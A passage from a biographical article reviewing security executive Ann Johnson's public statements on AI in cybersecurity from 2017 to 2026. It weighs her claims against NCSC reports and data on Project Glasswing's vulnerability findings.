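A biography is reasonable evidence that Johnson held a post at some point, because a false claim about a named company would be easy to expose. It doesn't reliably show that she still holds the post, and it gives little idea of how much work was involved. An adviser might speak to a company every week or attend one meeting a year.

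One copy of The CyberWire's page for *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* lists her as a deputy CISO in the description at the top but as an executive security advisor in the note about the host. The newest episode on the page is from 3 February 2026, by which time DeGrippo had the deputy CISO job. The note about the host is probably more recent, and it supports the view that Johnson spent her last months at Microsoft as an adviser.

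## Public statements on AI (2017 to 2026)

Johnson has said since at least 2017 that AI will help attackers as well as defenders, and she has usually been optimistic about the defenders. She spoke as an executive of Microsoft and then of Mastercard, which both sell the kind of tools she recommends.

### Fewer false alarms (2017 to 2020)

At the Interpol World congress in 2017, Johnson told Microsoft, "We have AI, but so do the bad guys." She expected criminals to soon use AI to create more sophisticated threats, such as malware that adapts "in the wild". Simple malware behaves the same way on every computer, so security programs can recognise it from an earlier copy, but adaptive malware might change its code or stay inactive when it detects a defence.

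She also called AI "the step change that we have all been waiting for". She said it would help defenders analyse new malware faster and might warn them, for example, that ten computers in a data centre were about to go down. But she said that expensive technology would not help a company that neglected basics such as installing updates and limiting administrators' privileges.

Her malware forecast had no date, but something close to it has since happened. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop reporter Derek B. Johnson (2026) wrote that analysts increasingly see hackers build new malware for each attack, which makes the hackers harder to identify by their tools. These hackers change the malware between attacks, whereas she seems to have meant malware that changes by itself.

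By 2019 her main theme was the workload in security operations centres. In Microsoft's *Announcing new cloud-based technology to empower cyber defenders* (2019), she wrote that many defenders spent their days chasing false alarms. The post announced Azure Sentinel, a service that collects security records from across an organisation and picks out the suspicious ones. She wrote that it had cut "alert fatigue" by up to 90% for early customers, but did not explain how Microsoft measured this. IT World Canada quoted her at the launch as saying there were too few defenders to keep up with the money criminals could make.

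Johnson used Lego to explain the idea in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews*, also from 2019. She said an analyst given the same Millennium Falcon kit every day would get bored, so she wanted AI to handle the simple, repetitive alerts and leave the complicated ones to people. Microsoft was testing this in its own security operations centre, where AI sorted the queue so that analysts could start the day with the few incidents likely to be real.

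Johnson distinguished AI from machine learning in the interview. She said machine learning could already recognise known malware, but AI would add the ability to judge things nobody had seen before. For example, if a new type of camera joined the office network, AI would monitor its behaviour and classify it as safe or dangerous. Few people would now make this distinction, because most modern AI is based on machine learning.

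She also said that AI would not replace the people in a security operations centre "in my lifetime", because much of their work resembles police work. She said she could teach a computer to do forensics, but not to follow a trail of evidence to find out who broke in and why. She hired many former police officers for this reason.

Her post of 20 February 2020, again for Microsoft, gave larger numbers. She wrote that Microsoft's products could automate 97% of the routine tasks that had taken up defenders' time two years earlier, and that in December 2019 Sentinel had reduced nearly 50 billion suspicious signals inside Microsoft to 25 incidents for staff to investigate. The second figure shows how much Sentinel filtered out, but not how many real attacks it missed. The post announced several products, so both numbers are best read as advertising.

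#### Bias and the podcast

Johnson was also concerned about bias in these years. She told Computer Weekly that the industry would always have a bias problem if it kept hiring people with the same background and education, who "all think alike". She wanted people from the liberal arts and social sciences to help program AI, and agreed when the interviewer suggested that Microsoft should employ philosophers.

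She returned to the subject in the second episode of Afternoon Cyber Tea, where she and Jane Frankland discussed chatbot security and the risk that AI would copy cultural bias. In her post about the episode for Microsoft, Johnson wrote that they both thought more diverse AI teams could help. The suggestion is reasonable, but a diverse team can still train a chatbot on biased text, and she did not discuss how to test for that.

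In later episodes, Rob Suárez talked about the ethical use of AI in healthcare, and David Gee, a former CISO, discussed how AI and regulation were changing the CISO's job. The CyberWire's descriptions of these episodes include the topics but not who held which view, so they are weak evidence of what Johnson thinks.

### What AI can and cannot do (2025)

Johnson discussed AI most broadly on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud in early 2025, a few weeks before that year's RSA Conference. She said every vendor there now attached AI to its products, and agreed with the host, Corey Quinn, that many were relabelling what they already sold.

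Johnson described security as "a big data problem". A company under attack probably already has the records that would show it, but can't search them fast enough. For example, an intruder might leave a strange sign-in on Monday, a new administrator account on Tuesday and a large download on Thursday, each in a different log. An analyst who sees these events separately may ignore them, but software can connect them by analyzing all the logs together.

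Johnson thought AI agents could already automate 90 or 95% of the work in a security operations centre, leaving the hardest tasks to people. She said companies only had to put the existing technology in place. This is hard to reconcile with her 2020 post, in which she wrote that Microsoft's products could already automate 97% of routine tasks. The 2020 figure probably covered a much narrower set of tasks, in which case it was a poor measure of how much work analysts still had to do.

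Outside security, she hoped AI would predict shortages of food and water. If it could show that part of sub-Saharan Africa would become uninhabitable by 2040, governments could try to prevent this or plan for people to move. Quinn pointed out that a climate model is very different from asking ChatGPT what will happen. Johnson replied that statistics describes the present or the past, while she was talking about prediction. This distinction is doubtful, because forecasting is a large part of statistics and AI systems that make such predictions use statistical methods.

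Johnson didn't want AI to write books, which she regards as art, and she agreed with Quinn that nobody should try to replace every part of humanity with AI.

#### Same criminals, new methods

SecurityWeek's undated interview with Johnson and Mark Russinovich most likely appeared in 2025. In the article, Kevin Townsend wrote about 2024 in the past tense and called Johnson a deputy CISO, a job she had left by 15 December 2025.

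Townsend asked both of them about future threats. Russinovich named nation states and AI, and said attackers would use AI to probe and attack systems automatically, which "wasn't possible before". Johnson said, "I don't think the threat landscape evolves all that much." She expected governments to keep spying and criminals to keep using ransomware and business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

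Johnson argues that attackers' motives and targets stay much the same while their methods change. A fraudster in 2015 might have written a clumsy email asking the accounts department to pay a false invoice. With AI, the same fraudster can send a thousand well-written versions, each tailored to a different company. The aim is still to get someone to pay the invoice, so a rule that staff must telephone the supplier before changing bank details still helps.

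Johnson was talking about attackers' goals and Russinovich about their abilities, so both can be right. A large enough increase in attackers' speed could make old defences inadequate. For example, a company that takes a month to install an update can do so in time if attackers need a year to use the flaw, but not if they need an afternoon.

### Mythos and secure by design (2026)

By April 2026 Johnson put much more weight on AI. Anthropic, an AI company, had just announced its Claude Mythos model and, through Project Glasswing, given it to selected organisations to look for flaws in important software. Johnson told Rubin that the "paradigm has shifted again" in the two weeks since, and that the industry had to return to fundamentals and to "secure by design", which means building security into a product from the start.

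A programmer who forgets to check what visitors type into a web form, for example, may let an attacker read the whole customer database. Such a mistake could once go unnoticed for years. If a model can find it in an hour, the company needs to find it before the product goes on sale. As Johnson wrote in her article for Mastercard, *Security in the age of agentic* (2026), "a hacker cannot exploit a vulnerability that does not exist".

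The principle is much less useful for software that is already in use. For such software, Johnson recommended in the same article reviewing old systems and automating updates, because attackers now needed hours instead of days to exploit a new flaw. She wrote that most breaches still had the same three causes as decades ago: stolen credentials, missing updates and exceptions to security rules. She also wanted large companies to help protect small ones that can't afford advanced tools, since criminals can use data stolen from one organisation to attack others.

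#### Checking a shopping agent

Johnson gave Rubin three uses for AI in security. The first was helping to check that AI agents do what they should. Her example was an agent that would find the pair of shoes with the best price, shipping and availability, so that she didn't have to search 20 websites. She didn't explain how AI would help to check the agent, but the need for checking is clearer if the agent also buys the shoes.

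Suppose she gives it a limit of $120. When the agent visits the 20 shops, each is dealing with a program instead of a person. A shop that blocks all bots will lose the sale, but admitting them all would also let in bots that test stolen card numbers. In her May article, Johnson proposed "Know Your Agent" controls, which would catalogue and track bots so that the shop could tell them apart.

The agent then chooses the cheapest offer, which may come from a fake shop. Johnson's "Know Your Merchant" controls would separate real websites from fraudulent ones. When the agent pays, the bank or card network has to confirm that it is acting for Johnson and has kept to the $120 limit. An order for six pairs, sent to an address she has never used, should raise an alarm. People can't check millions of purchases this way, so AI would compare each agent's behaviour with its instructions and flag anything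 unusual.

These checks are less useful if the agent has permission but makes a bad choice. In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Umoh (2026) describes an agent that stays within its budget but books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told Umoh that part of the answer was to let a person refuse the purchase. That should catch some mistakes, but a customer who has to check every order saves less time.

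#### Security operations and non-human identities

Johnson's second use for AI was the automated security operations centre, an idea she had promoted since 2019. The earlier version mostly sorted alerts, but in the newer one AI would also hunt for intruders and repair weaknesses.

The third was managing non-human identities, the credentials by which a network recognises a device, program or AI agent. Johnson said the industry knew how to manage human identities but had done less well with non-human ones because there are so many. A company with 1,000 employees may have tens of thousands of devices and programs with credentials. When an employee leaves, the personnel department asks for the account to be closed, but often nobody does the same for a forgotten program.

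Johnson mentioned healthcare devices, automated mining vehicles and oil rigs, which stay in service for decades. If a hospital pump that normally contacts one server starts trying to reach the payroll system, for example, she expects AI to notice faster than other tools, work out whether the pump is under attack or just broken, and eventually install the repair automatically. Installing the repair is the hardest step. A year earlier, she had said on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud that owners often can't update such equipment or put it behind a firewall, because it has to keep working.

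### Are the defenders ahead?

Johnson told Rubin that AI would be "a step change" for both attackers and defenders, but that "the good guys are going to stay ahead". She gave no date and did not say how to measure who is ahead. Judging by the three uses she gave, her reasoning seems to be that defenders have a lot of data about their own systems and AI will finally let them use it quickly.

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has argued the opposite. Alexander Martin (2026) reported on his blog post in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon argued that an attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often has no clear sign of success, and it works on live systems. If it blocks the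 wrong connection, it may shut down the business it is supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each action.

This objection is strong against Johnson's second use for AI but weaker against sorting alerts, where a mistake usually does less immediate damage. Chismon himself recommended starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports.

When Martin wrote, software makers had released a record number of updates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Derek Johnson, attackers were combining cheap AI models with software made for testing defences. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes, a kind of flaw that secure design should prevent.

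The same findings support what Ann Johnson told SecurityWeek. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, is also similar to her argument. It says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed and scale.

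The evidence also supports Russinovich's emphasis on AI. A week after the NCSC reported the rise in attacks, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for all organisations. Criminals used cheap models in the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn, and stronger models may allow new kinds of attack.

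#### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is one test of the defenders' speed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public register listed 5,276 flaws after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Software maintainers had fixed 217 of them. They had received reports of another 4,866 that had no recorded fix, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

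Only about 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a fix. Some of the others may not need one, because some AI-generated reports describe problems that don't exist. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19. Even false reports take time to check, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. These projects are a good example of the small players Johnson wanted larger companies to support.

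The figures are a limited measure of defence in general, because the register covers only open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The backlog has done little visible harm so far. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two.

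Automatic updates, which Johnson recommends, install a fix only once it exists, so they would not clear this backlog. Someone still has to confirm and fix most of these flaws. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

AI could also write the repairs, but the results so far are poor. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under varying conditions (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program worked. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

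On balance, the evidence from late 2026 supports Johnson's view that attackers' aims stay the same, but it doesn't settle her forecast. Attacks have become faster and cheaper, and AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. However, the NCSC's advice implies that organisations that do the basics can still stop nearly all of these attacks. These organisations may well stay ahead, while those that run old systems and update late fall further behind.

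Her employers' products also matter when weighing her advice. Microsoft sold Azure Sentinel when she recommended AI for sorting alerts. Mastercard sells Agent Pay, which lets AI agents make purchases, and owns Recorded Future, which Mastercard (2026) promotes as a way to identify new cyber risks. Human Security, where she is a director, detects bots. None of this makes her wrong. The NCSC gives similar advice about zero trust and basic security measures, but her confidence in automated defence has less independent support.

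### Regulation and loss of control

In these interviews and articles, Johnson doesn't say whether governments should regulate AI. She mentioned regulators to Rubin only as possible partners for Mastercard.

She also doesn't discuss people losing control of AI or misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). She comes closest when she calls for checking that agents do what they should and for telling good agents from harmful ones, which she presents mainly as a matter of fraud and security. She may have said more elsewhere, particularly in her many podcast interviews.

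McLaughlin did address the subject for Mastercard in his October interview with Umoh. He said the company needed to know which agent was making a purchase, who had permitted it and what it was allowed to buy.
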